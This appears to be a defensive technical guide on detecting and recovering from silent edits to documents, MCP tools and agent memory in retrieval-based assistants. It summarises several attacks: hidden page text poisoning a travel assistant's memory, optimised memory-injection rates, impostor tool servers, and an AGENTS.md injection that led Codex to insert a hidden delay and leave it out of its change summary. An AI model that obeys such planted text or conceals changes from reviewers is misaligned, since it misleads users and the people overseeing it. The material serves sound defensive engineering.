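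Some behaviour can be tested without a stored answer. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) specifies how edits to documents should affect a system's answers. Reformatting an irrelevant document should not change the answer, changing a fact should update the answer to match, and deleting the supporting passage should produce an "I don't know" response. The researchers made more than 28,000 alterations across five datasets, and between 4.9% and 10.2% produced a response that broke these rules.

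Kim and colleagues altered some source documents before the software split them into passages, and in other tests altered the passages just before the model received them. The two methods exposed largely different faults. A team that only pastes the new text straight into the model's input will therefore miss problems with splitting and search. Using both methods helps to locate a fault, because search can't have caused one that appears when the model receives the passage directly.

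#### Why faithfulness scores miss a false source

Many teams use software to calculate a *faithfulness* score, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. This can expose a model that invents a returns policy. But if a supplier's page wrongly lists the returns period as 14 days, an assistant that repeats the error gets a perfect score, while one that gives the correct period scores lower.

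Yang, Ma and Du (2026) show in *RAGStress* how far accuracy can fall in this situation. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then made false versions of each. A small model answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without any articles, 98.6% with the clean ones, and 27% with the false ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The clean articles state the correct answer, so 98.6% is higher than a shop could expect. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that faithfully follows its documents has to override a false one to answer correctly. The shop's model can't do that because it never learned the supplier's terms.

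Kim and colleagues used F1 to compare their before-and-after check with RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic scores that includes faithfulness. F1 penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best RAGAS score reached an F1 of 0.570, while their own check reached between 0.927 and 1.000. Their check had an advantage because they had made the alterations and knew what each should do. After a silent edit, the shop doesn't know what the change should do until somebody has read the changed text and found out whether it is true.

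### How many questions to ask

Suppose an edit changes a share *p* of all answers, and the shop picks *n* test questions at random from its customers' real ones. Each question has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing the edit, so the probability that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Page | Share of answers affected | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Returns page, behind 200 answers a day | 2% | 149 |
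| Page behind ten answers a day | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Page behind five answers a day | 0.05% | 5,990 |

When *p* is small, the number of questions needed is about 3 divided by *p*. These figures assume that the edit changes every answer that draws on the page. If it changes only half of the answers that draw on the returns page, *p* is 1% and the shop needs 299 questions.

A random set of questions large enough to cover rarely used pages would take many model calls to run, and an unusual page can matter a great deal to the few customers who need it. Writing questions for each important document and running them whenever that document changes takes far fewer calls. Five questions on the returns page, each run five times on both snapshots, take 50 model calls, compared with 29,950 for running 2,995 random questions as often.

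The test questions need answers that would change if the page were edited. Suppose one version of a returns policy allows 14 days and the other allows 30. A question about returning a mixer after one week or five weeks has the same answer under both versions, so only a question about a delay between 14 and 30 days, such as three weeks, detects the edit. For each important page, the author should list the facts that could cost a customer or the shop money and write at least one question that depends on each. At five questions per page, the 100 highest-scoring pages in the inventory need 500 questions.

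A random set is still useful, because the questions written for a warranty page won't show that the page's new paragraph has pushed the returns terms out of the model's input. The shop can run 149 random questions every night and add the questions for pages on related subjects whenever a page changes.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change of model, prompt or search ranking, and after "major updates" to the documents. That last condition is too narrow for this risk, because changing two digits on a returns page would hardly count as a major update. Any change to the text of an important page should trigger a rerun of the test questions about that page.

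### False alarms from random variation

The figure of 149 questions also depends on answers changing only when the documents do. At the 10.9% rate of disagreement that Ning and Li found within a snapshot, about 16 of the 149 answers would differ between two runs with no edit, while the change to the returns page would account for only three. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to the "flaky tests" of ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the program.

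Repeating each question helps. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one other answer 5% of the time. A program compares the most common answer from each snapshot and raises an alarm if they differ.

| Runs per snapshot | False alarms per question | False alarms in 149 questions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 14 | 298 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2 | 894 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.3 | 1,490 |

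If the model gives two answers to a question equally often, repetition doesn't help. Which answer is most common is a matter of luck, so the alarm goes off half the time however often the test runs. Usually, either the question is ambiguous or the shop's own pages contradict each other. The shop can find these questions in advance by comparing the old snapshot with itself.

A single failure is also weaker evidence than several related ones. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that testers should judge groups of questions with related meanings, because single questions are too erratic and an average over the whole set is too coarse. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. Testing for such a drop across all 149 random questions would probably miss a change in the answers to the three that depend on the returns page. The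 same test, run only on the five questions written for that page, would be unlikely to miss a change in all five answers.

### Telling a document change from a model change

Sometimes the documents and the model change in the same week. The shop can separate the effects by running its questions on all four combinations of old and new. Suppose the shares of correct answers are:

| | Old documents | New documents |
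|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 94% |
| New model | 90% | 80% |

Changing only the documents lowers the figure by one point, and changing only the model lowers it by five. If these effects added up, changing both would give 89%. The actual figure is 80%, so another nine points come from the combination. For example, a supplier may have moved its exceptions into a table that the old model read correctly and the new one misreads. A team that compared only the first and last figures would see the 15-point drop but could easily blame the wrong cause. Ning and Li kept the model fixed, so their study doesn't show how common such combined effects are.

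A provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name. *AgentAssay* gives an illustrative case in which a support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced model update. To detect such changes, the shop can run a fixed set of questions every day with the same stored passages. Because this rules out the documents and the search, a shift larger than the usual variation must come from the model, the provider's settings or the shop's own code, which the shop can check. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more formal version, Model Equality Testing, which uses a statistical test on samples of answers to check whether a service still provides the model that a customer trusted.

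#### When the old model is gone

Providers retire models, and when they update one silently, the old version may never have had its own address. The shop can then no longer run the old model to fill in the top row of the table, but if it saved that model's answers based on the old documents, it still has the 95%. It can also run the current model on both sets of documents to get the 90% and the 80%.

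Those three figures are enough for most decisions. Switching to the new model lowered the score by five points on the old documents, and then switching to the new documents lowered it by another ten. The shop can't tell whether the old model would have done better on the new documents, but that no longer affects customers. The shop only needs to decide whether to accept the new documents with its current model.

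Saved answers are useful only if the shop also kept the passages, the settings and several answers to each question. With one answer per question, it can't tell the effect of a model change from random variation. When a provider announces a retirement date, the shop should run all four combinations while the old model and its replacement are both available.

If nobody saved anything, a model with downloadable weights can stand in for the hosted one. The shop runs it on its own computers, where no provider can change it, and tests it on the old and new snapshots. Any clear difference must come from the documents. However, this model may process a page differently from the hosted one, so finding no difference is weaker evidence that the documents had no effect on the hosted model.

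### Checking a tool against recorded answers

Test questions check the whole application. A team can also test an MCP tool directly, to detect changes to its code when its description has stayed the same. Chen and colleagues built a program, ProbeID, that does this with recorded *probes*, which are test requests that fit the tool's input format.

When a team approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 probes and stores the tool's responses. Before a later use, it secretly selects some of the probes, sends them again and compares the new responses with the stored ones. Before comparing them, it removes items that should vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the fields in a standard order.

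The comparison produces a distance between 0 and 1. A single value scores 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, and a record's distance is the average over its fields. If a postage tool returns five fields and only the price has changed, the distance for that probe is 0.2. ProbeID then averages the distances across all probes.

It accepts a tool only if this average is no higher than the tool's normal variation at approval plus an allowance for chance. With *m* probes and a 5% error limit, the allowance for a single tool is:

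√(ln 40 / 2*m*)

The distance limit is 0.06 for 512 probes, 0.24 for 32 and 0.51 for seven. With a single probe it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so ProbeID can't reject anything. If several tools claim the same identity, ProbeID chooses the one closest to the record. It *abstains* (makes no choice) if the closest is too far away or the two closest are nearly tied. The application can then ask a person.

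The probes have to be secret because an attacker who knew them could answer them correctly and alter every other answer. If a false tool gives the genuine answer to 90% of requests, the chance of catching it with *m* secret probes is 1 − 0.9<sup>*m*</sup>, the same formula as for the test questions. For 16 probes this gives 81%, and Chen and colleagues measured 84%.

In a test with eight impostors that copied the genuine tool's description, ProbeID picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that read only the descriptions did little better than guessing. A simpler check for whether the responses exactly matched the stored ones did equally well. On tools whose answers don't vary, the exact check also needed fewer probes, because it counts one changed field as a full mismatch instead of a fifth of one. Having stored responses to compare against therefore matters more than the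 choice of distance rule.

#### Tools that changed under the same version number

Chen and colleagues also recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers did not change, but the responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

None of the seven changes was evidence of an attack. Three were in weather tools, whose responses changed with the weather. The fourth was in a tool that recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the original responses was 0.10 after one day and reached 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The last three tools changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers relied on a library whose version nobody had pinned, and the new copy worded its error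 messages differently.

The researchers found the seven changes by examining the records. When they applied an automatic check, the exact-equality rule with at most 32 probes, to the final week's data, it rejected only three of the seven. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded probe, too few for the rule to reject any change. The weather tools have the opposite problem, because a correct new forecast looks like a fault. A team could test such tools with probes that have a fixed answer, such as the temperature on a past date.

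#### Wrong results in successful tasks

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on an agent by running 16 tasks that used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the tools' servers with altered ones that had the same names and descriptions. Afterwards they sent each of the agent's requests to the genuine server to find out which values had been wrong.

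| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The numbers of affected tasks were the same in three repetitions, but 16 tasks is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

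The success score stayed at 100% because it measured whether the agent appeared to complete the task. An agent that receives a wrong body-mass index can still write a complete report around it, and a judge without the correct figure has no basis for marking it down. The judge in this study was also the same model as the agent, and on average it rated completeness slightly higher with the altered servers than with the genuine ones. A company that monitors only how many tasks its agents complete could therefore miss this kind of harm.

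All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has already stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used invented names, so the genuine and altered tools both replied that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts several measurements at once. The generator produced only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the altered server got wrong. The distance was zero for both tools, so repeating those probes would not have helped. A team can avoid some of these gaps by building probes from its own logs and by storing a matrix in a sandbox before asking for its determinant.

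Full checks also require many probe calls, about 500 each. Testing for exact equality with 32 probes per check used about a fifteenth as many calls and left 22 wrong values and eight affected tasks, although Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results.

Probes cannot detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged. For example, an email server like postmark-mcp, which secretly copied messages to an outsider, could return the usual confirmation and pass every test.

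### Checking responses during normal use

A program can instead watch the responses to an agent's real requests, which would include requests about stored matrices. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against MCP servers that behave normally for a number of calls and then become malicious. Its defence, SHIELD, uses the initial period of normal behaviour to learn which fields a tool usually returns, how many records it returns, and the range of its numbers. It then blocks responses that depart from this pattern.

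Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a hostile response. SHIELD reduced this to 42.7%. It was least effective against servers that withheld data, since it can't restore what the server never sent. It was also weak against servers that returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. Those attacks still succeeded 74.0% of the time, down from 90.6%, because the data looked normal in every respect.

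SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses, a rate Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. But their tests allowed an agent up to 15 calls per session. If the errors were independent, about 70% of sessions with 15 honest responses would include at least one false alarm.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also argue that the honest period makes the agent more vulnerable to the attack that follows. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't compare the attacks with servers that were hostile from the first call, and they leave tests with different starting points to future work. Each test also ran within one session, so it can't show how an agent reacts when a guide changes after fifty successful installations.

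An attacker could get past SHIELD by changing the numbers gradually, so that no single step looks unusual. Comparing each response with those recorded at approval, as ProbeID does, would reveal the accumulated change if a probe reaches it.

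## Limiting, tracing and undoing the effects of a bad edit

A bad edit can do damage before a monitor or a test detects it. With a half-day review, a lasting mistake on the returns page reaches about 100 customers, and a coding agent can install the wrong package in a single run. The amount of harm done in that time depends on what the system can do with the text it reads.

### Actions that a document cannot trigger alone

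A company can limit the damage from a bad edit by listing actions that a source document alone cannot justify. These actions also require something else, such as an employee's approval or a record in the company's own database. The program that carries out the model's requests has to enforce this list. If the rule were only in the prompt, the model would receive it in the same input as the document's text and might follow the document instead.

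*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of this kind for scientists who run computing jobs with the help of agents. The agents can read logs and documentation without asking, so finding out why a job failed stays fast. By default, they can also change files in the user's own project. Submitting a job requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Limiting totals can be even cheaper. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, and a bad edit changes the return period from 30 days to 300. If 20 extra customers a day claim $150 each, the shop loses $3,000 a day. Limiting automatic refunds for one manufacturer's goods to $600 a day would cap the loss at that amount. If genuine refunds for those goods rarely exceed $450 a day, employees will seldom have to step in.

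A stricter rule blocks an agent from using sensitive tools once outside text has entered its task. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* reports that a team at the chip maker NVIDIA similarly recommends keeping untrusted data away from sensitive tools or having a person approve using them together. But an agent that installs a database needs both the vendor's guide and the ability to run commands, so this rule would interrupt every installation.

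For that agent, a sandbox that has no access keys and permits few outgoing connections is more practical. In Kao and colleagues' OpenDevin test, blocking outgoing traffic prevented a leak after the model had written the correct command for it. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

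### Confirmation before installing software

Asking a developer to approve every command is a weak safeguard because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In a test by Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). If the testers' mistakes and the classifier's were independent, adding human review to the classifier would reduce the share of missed commands only from 11% to about 9.5%.

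Anthropic was testing its own product, and an outside test of an earlier version had much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were file edits, which bypassed the classifier. The 89% figure may therefore not hold when the danger depends on context.

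The information in an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

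It is better to ask people for approval rarely, and only for decisions that matter. The team can keep a list of approved package versions and their hashes, with a program that lets agents install these freely and blocks anything else until a person approves it. Each request should show the package's name, owner and age, and the document that recommended it. If a company's agents do 40 tasks a week and one in eight needs a package that isn't on the list, there will be five requests a week. At five minutes each, checking them takes 25 minutes a week, plus the time agents spend waiting.

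This program would have blocked the fake package in every run of the Context Hub test, whichever model requested it, but it would not have kept the package's name out of CLAUDE.md.

Skills are harder to approve automatically. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Trust No Skill*, compared what 49,943 public skills claimed to do with what their code and instructions contained. They found at least one mismatch in 80% of the skills, but attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversights such as poor documentation. A rule that blocked every skill with a mismatch would block four in five. They recommend a mandatory security review for the 5% with a suspicious chain of steps, such as reading a password and sending it elsewhere. A program made these classifications, so the 5% are not confirmed attacks.

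### A second source for costly decisions

Before an expensive decision, the system can require a second, independent source to confirm a fact. If a supplier's bank details change, for example, an employee could call the phone number in the signed contract. A phone number on the page that announced the new account would not be independent, because whoever changed the account could also have changed the phone number. If ten suppliers change their details each month and each call takes 15 minutes, the checks take two and a half hours a month, and some payments go out a day late.

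Suppose two sources each have the wrong figure 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. They disagree in about 2% of cases, and a person has to resolve those. If the second source copies the first, both are wrong in 1% of cases and they never disagree. Another retailer's page may well copy the appliance maker's terms, so it adds little to a check of the return period. The supply contract is a better second source, and the shop needs to consult it only once for each new version of the page.

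### A record for every answer

Some wrong answers will reach customers despite these limits. To find them, the shop has to save a record with each answer.

| What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Address | Which page the text came from |
| Hash of the extracted text | Which version of the page it was |
| Time of reading | When the application fetched that version |
| Passages in the model's input | Whether the model received the changed sentence |

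The record also needs the time of the answer and a number that links it to the conversation or order. The shop stores one copy of each page version alongside these records. For an agent, the record should include the actions it took afterward, such as the commands it ran, the packages it installed and the files it wrote.

Suppose the supplier changes 30 days to 14 by mistake at ten o'clock on Monday and corrects the page at the same time on Wednesday. The shop reads the page live and first hears of the mistake from a complaint on Friday. It looks up the version that says 14, searches its records for that hash, and finds 400 answers. It then compares them with the order dates:

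- 90 customers had bought their appliance between 14 and 30 days earlier. The assistant wrongly told them that they were too late, so the shop contacts them first and extends any deadline that has since passed.
- 250 had bought within the previous 14 days. They could still return the appliance but heard too early a deadline, so they get a correction.
- 60 had bought more than 30 days earlier. They were too late under either version and need no message.

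If the shop had kept only the page's address and the time of each answer, it would know that 200 answers a day relied on the page but not which version each one used. Unless the supplier could say when the page changed, the shop would have to treat every answer since somebody last checked the page as suspect. If that check was 30 days ago, 6,000 answers would be suspect, 15 times as many as the edit affected. Even exact times from the supplier would not be enough to identify the affected answers if the website shows different text in different countries.

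The record for each answer should list every passage the model received, including those the answer did not cite. If another company's warranty page pushes the returns terms out of the model's input, investigators can search the records for answers about returns that the model gave without receiving those terms.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *MemAudit* that a system may not log the text it retrieved for an answer, and suggest rerunning the search to reconstruct it. This can work if the stored text has not changed, but not if the text came from a live page that the supplier has since corrected.

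#### Storage and privacy

The records take little space if the shop stores each page version only once. With 10,000 answers a day, 20 passages per answer and about 100 bytes per passage, they take 20 MB a day, or 7.3 GB a year. If 2,000 pages of about 8 KB each change twice a year, the page versions add about 48 MB in the first year. Saving the full text of every passage with every answer would take more than 230 GB a year.

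Privacy is the harder problem because a record that identifies affected customers also reveals what they asked. A question about returning a medical device, for example, can reveal an illness. The shop can store the source records separately from the conversations, link them by order number instead of name, and let only a few employees combine the two.

It also needs a deletion date. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. The shop might delete the link to the customer after 90 days, which covers the 30-day return period and leaves two months to discover a mistake. It can keep the page versions and the anonymous counts for longer. If the shop discovers a mistake on day 100, it can no longer write to the affected customers and has to publish a general notice. It can't write to visitors who never gave any contact details,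 even within the 90 days.

### The recovery procedure

When the shop confirms that a page is wrong, it should take these steps in order.

1. Stop reading the source. The application blocks the page's address for both live reading and index refreshes, and refers questions about returns to an employee. Otherwise, the next refresh could bring the bad text back. The shop keeps a copy of the bad version for the later steps.
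2. Restore the last good snapshot. This is the last version that a person approved, which may be older than the one just before the alarm. If the supplier made a genuine change in the meantime, such as a new postal address for returns, somebody has to approve that separately.
3. Rebuild the index. Restoring the page may leave passages from the bad version in the index, so the program deletes every passage with that version's hash. It also clears any stored answers, and then asks several questions about returns to confirm the result.
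4. Find copies made from the bad text. These may be in customer notes, summaries, an assistant's memory, help pages or another team's index.
5. Correct past outputs. In the example, this means writing to the 90 customers first and then to the 250.
6. Tell the publisher. The message should give the wrong wording and the times at which the shop saw it, so that the supplier can warn others. The shop should use a contact from the contract, not from the altered page.
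7. Add a test question. Here it is the one about returning a mixer after three weeks, and the shop runs it before it unblocks the page.

This order works when the bad edit has led to wrong answers. If an agent has run a hostile command, part of step 5 has to happen at the same time as step 1. The company disconnects the affected computer and replaces its access keys using a clean computer, because a stolen key still works after the guide is restored.

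### False facts in an assistant's memory

Restoring the page and the index does not change what the application wrote while reading the bad text. Many assistants keep a *memory*, a set of notes they carry over to later conversations. *Memory poisoning* is an attack that plants a false or harmful note in that memory.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, which Faizan published for the security company Forcepoint in 2026, demonstrates an attack on a travel assistant. The assistant opens a web page about flight disruption, where hidden text near the bottom names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The software that extracts the page's text includes the hidden part, and the assistant saves the claim. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company. Correcting the page during that month would not have changed the recommendation, because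 the assistant had already saved the claim.

The demonstration is a small simulation, as Faizan points out, not a test of a real product. It contains no language model and instead picks out the false claim using fixed search patterns that match the page's wording. It therefore shows how a false fact can outlast its source, but not how often real assistants would store one.

His defence gives each note a risk score and rejects it at 50 points. In the published code, a note that the user hasn't confirmed starts with 25 points, and a word such as "booking" adds another 25, so the defence would reject even a harmless unconfirmed note about a customer's usual booking time. His format for the notes is more useful. Each note includes its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. If a new note contradicts an old one, the system asks the user before replacing anything.

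Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid optimised instructions in documents and counted how often an assistant stored the intended false memory. When the memory concerned preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of 500 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the memory was meant to change later actions, the rates in 200 cases were 91.5% and 6.5%. A cruder attack, which placed the claim in an invented user review, succeeded with GPT-5.5 in less than 5% of cases but with DeepSeek V4 in up to 79%. An honest mistake on a page comes with no instruction to remember it, so it probably enters memory less often than the optimised attack.

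The system retrieved the false memories for 90% to 98% of related requests, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Agents that retrieved one for a related task acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. After a clean-up, the shop therefore has to test the assistant with questions on the subject of the bad text, because general questions would seldom reveal a leftover note.

Companies are already trying to plant such notes. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links contained hidden instructions to remember a company as a recommended supplier. VPN Central's *AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks Target Assistant Memory* reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies. That count covers attempts and does not show how many succeeded.

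### Instruction files and the NVIDIA test

Coding agents also carry text from one session to the next in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's researchers made a harmful library for the Go programming language and added it to a small program. When the library detected that it was running inside OpenAI's Codex, it rewrote AGENTS.md with its own text.

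A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex followed the new file and added a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment meant to keep AI summarisers from mentioning it. The summary of the proposed change omitted the delay. The file also contained an order to ignore the developer's request, and the published program still had the old greeting. A developer who ran the program or read the changed lines would have noticed.

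NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of an already compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. OpenAI is right about the delay itself, because the library's code was already part of the program and could have paused it for five minutes without Codex.

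Removing the library would remove the delay if it were in the library's code, but Codex wrote it into the project's own code, where it remains. The altered AGENTS.md could also remain if someone saved it with the project.

Later research weakens the reply for other cases. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports on attacks by the security company Novee that began with a GitHub issue, a public message that anyone can post to a project. In the attack on OpenAI's Codex, instructions in a writable AGENTS.md file carried over from one stage of an automated workflow to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and described the file as untrusted input in its documentation.

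In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once a harmful rule is in such a file. They had found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own files using outside text, so they planted the rules themselves and ran each setting ten times. One rule required new code to print the user's private key. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time but never removed the rule from the file, so a weaker model could read it in a later session.

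Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code from the first session, which made the request look normal in the second. An identical first session in another experiment produced eight successes out of ten, so part of the rise may be chance. A different planted instruction was to install an outdated package. GPT-5.2 moved it from a preferences file into AGENTS.md, so restoring only the preferences file would not have removed it.

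A team can make instruction files read-only during builds, check their hashes at the start of each session, and require a person to review every change. These measures also prevent agents from recording useful lessons in the files by themselves.

### Finding the copies

Searching for the bad wording will miss many copies. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent may rewrite a page in its own words, and the resulting note then looks like the agent's own, with its origin on the web lost. For example, a search for the number 14 or the page's address would not find a note that a maker "gives customers two weeks".

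The best remedy is to save the source's address and hash with every note. Without them, the team can use the record of each task to list the tasks that read the bad version, then everything those tasks wrote, then any later tasks that read those notes or files. For example, if a company's agents open the installation guide five times a day and the bad edit lasts two days, ten tasks read it. If each wrote three notes or files, the team has 30 items to check, which takes an hour at two minutes each. Later tasks that used those items add to the list.

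Checking notes only when an agent writes them is not enough. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some notes become harmful only in combination with others, or when a later request triggers them. A stricter design in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps untrusted notes apart and admits them to trusted memory only in a fixed, structured form, which makes the memory safer but less expressive.

A team with no record of where its notes came from can replay a failure instead. Tan and colleagues remove one retrieved note at a time and check whether the harmful answer goes away. They also search for notes that contradict their neighbours. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, where 20% of the notes were harmful, deleting the notes identified this way cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero. Deleting the same number of notes at random left the rate at 74%. With a DeepSeek model, the attack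 still succeeded 10% of the time after the targeted deletion. Replay starts from a known failure, so it can't test a note that no request has yet triggered.

Restoring the whole memory from a backup made before the bad edit is quicker, but it deletes every genuine note the agents have written since.
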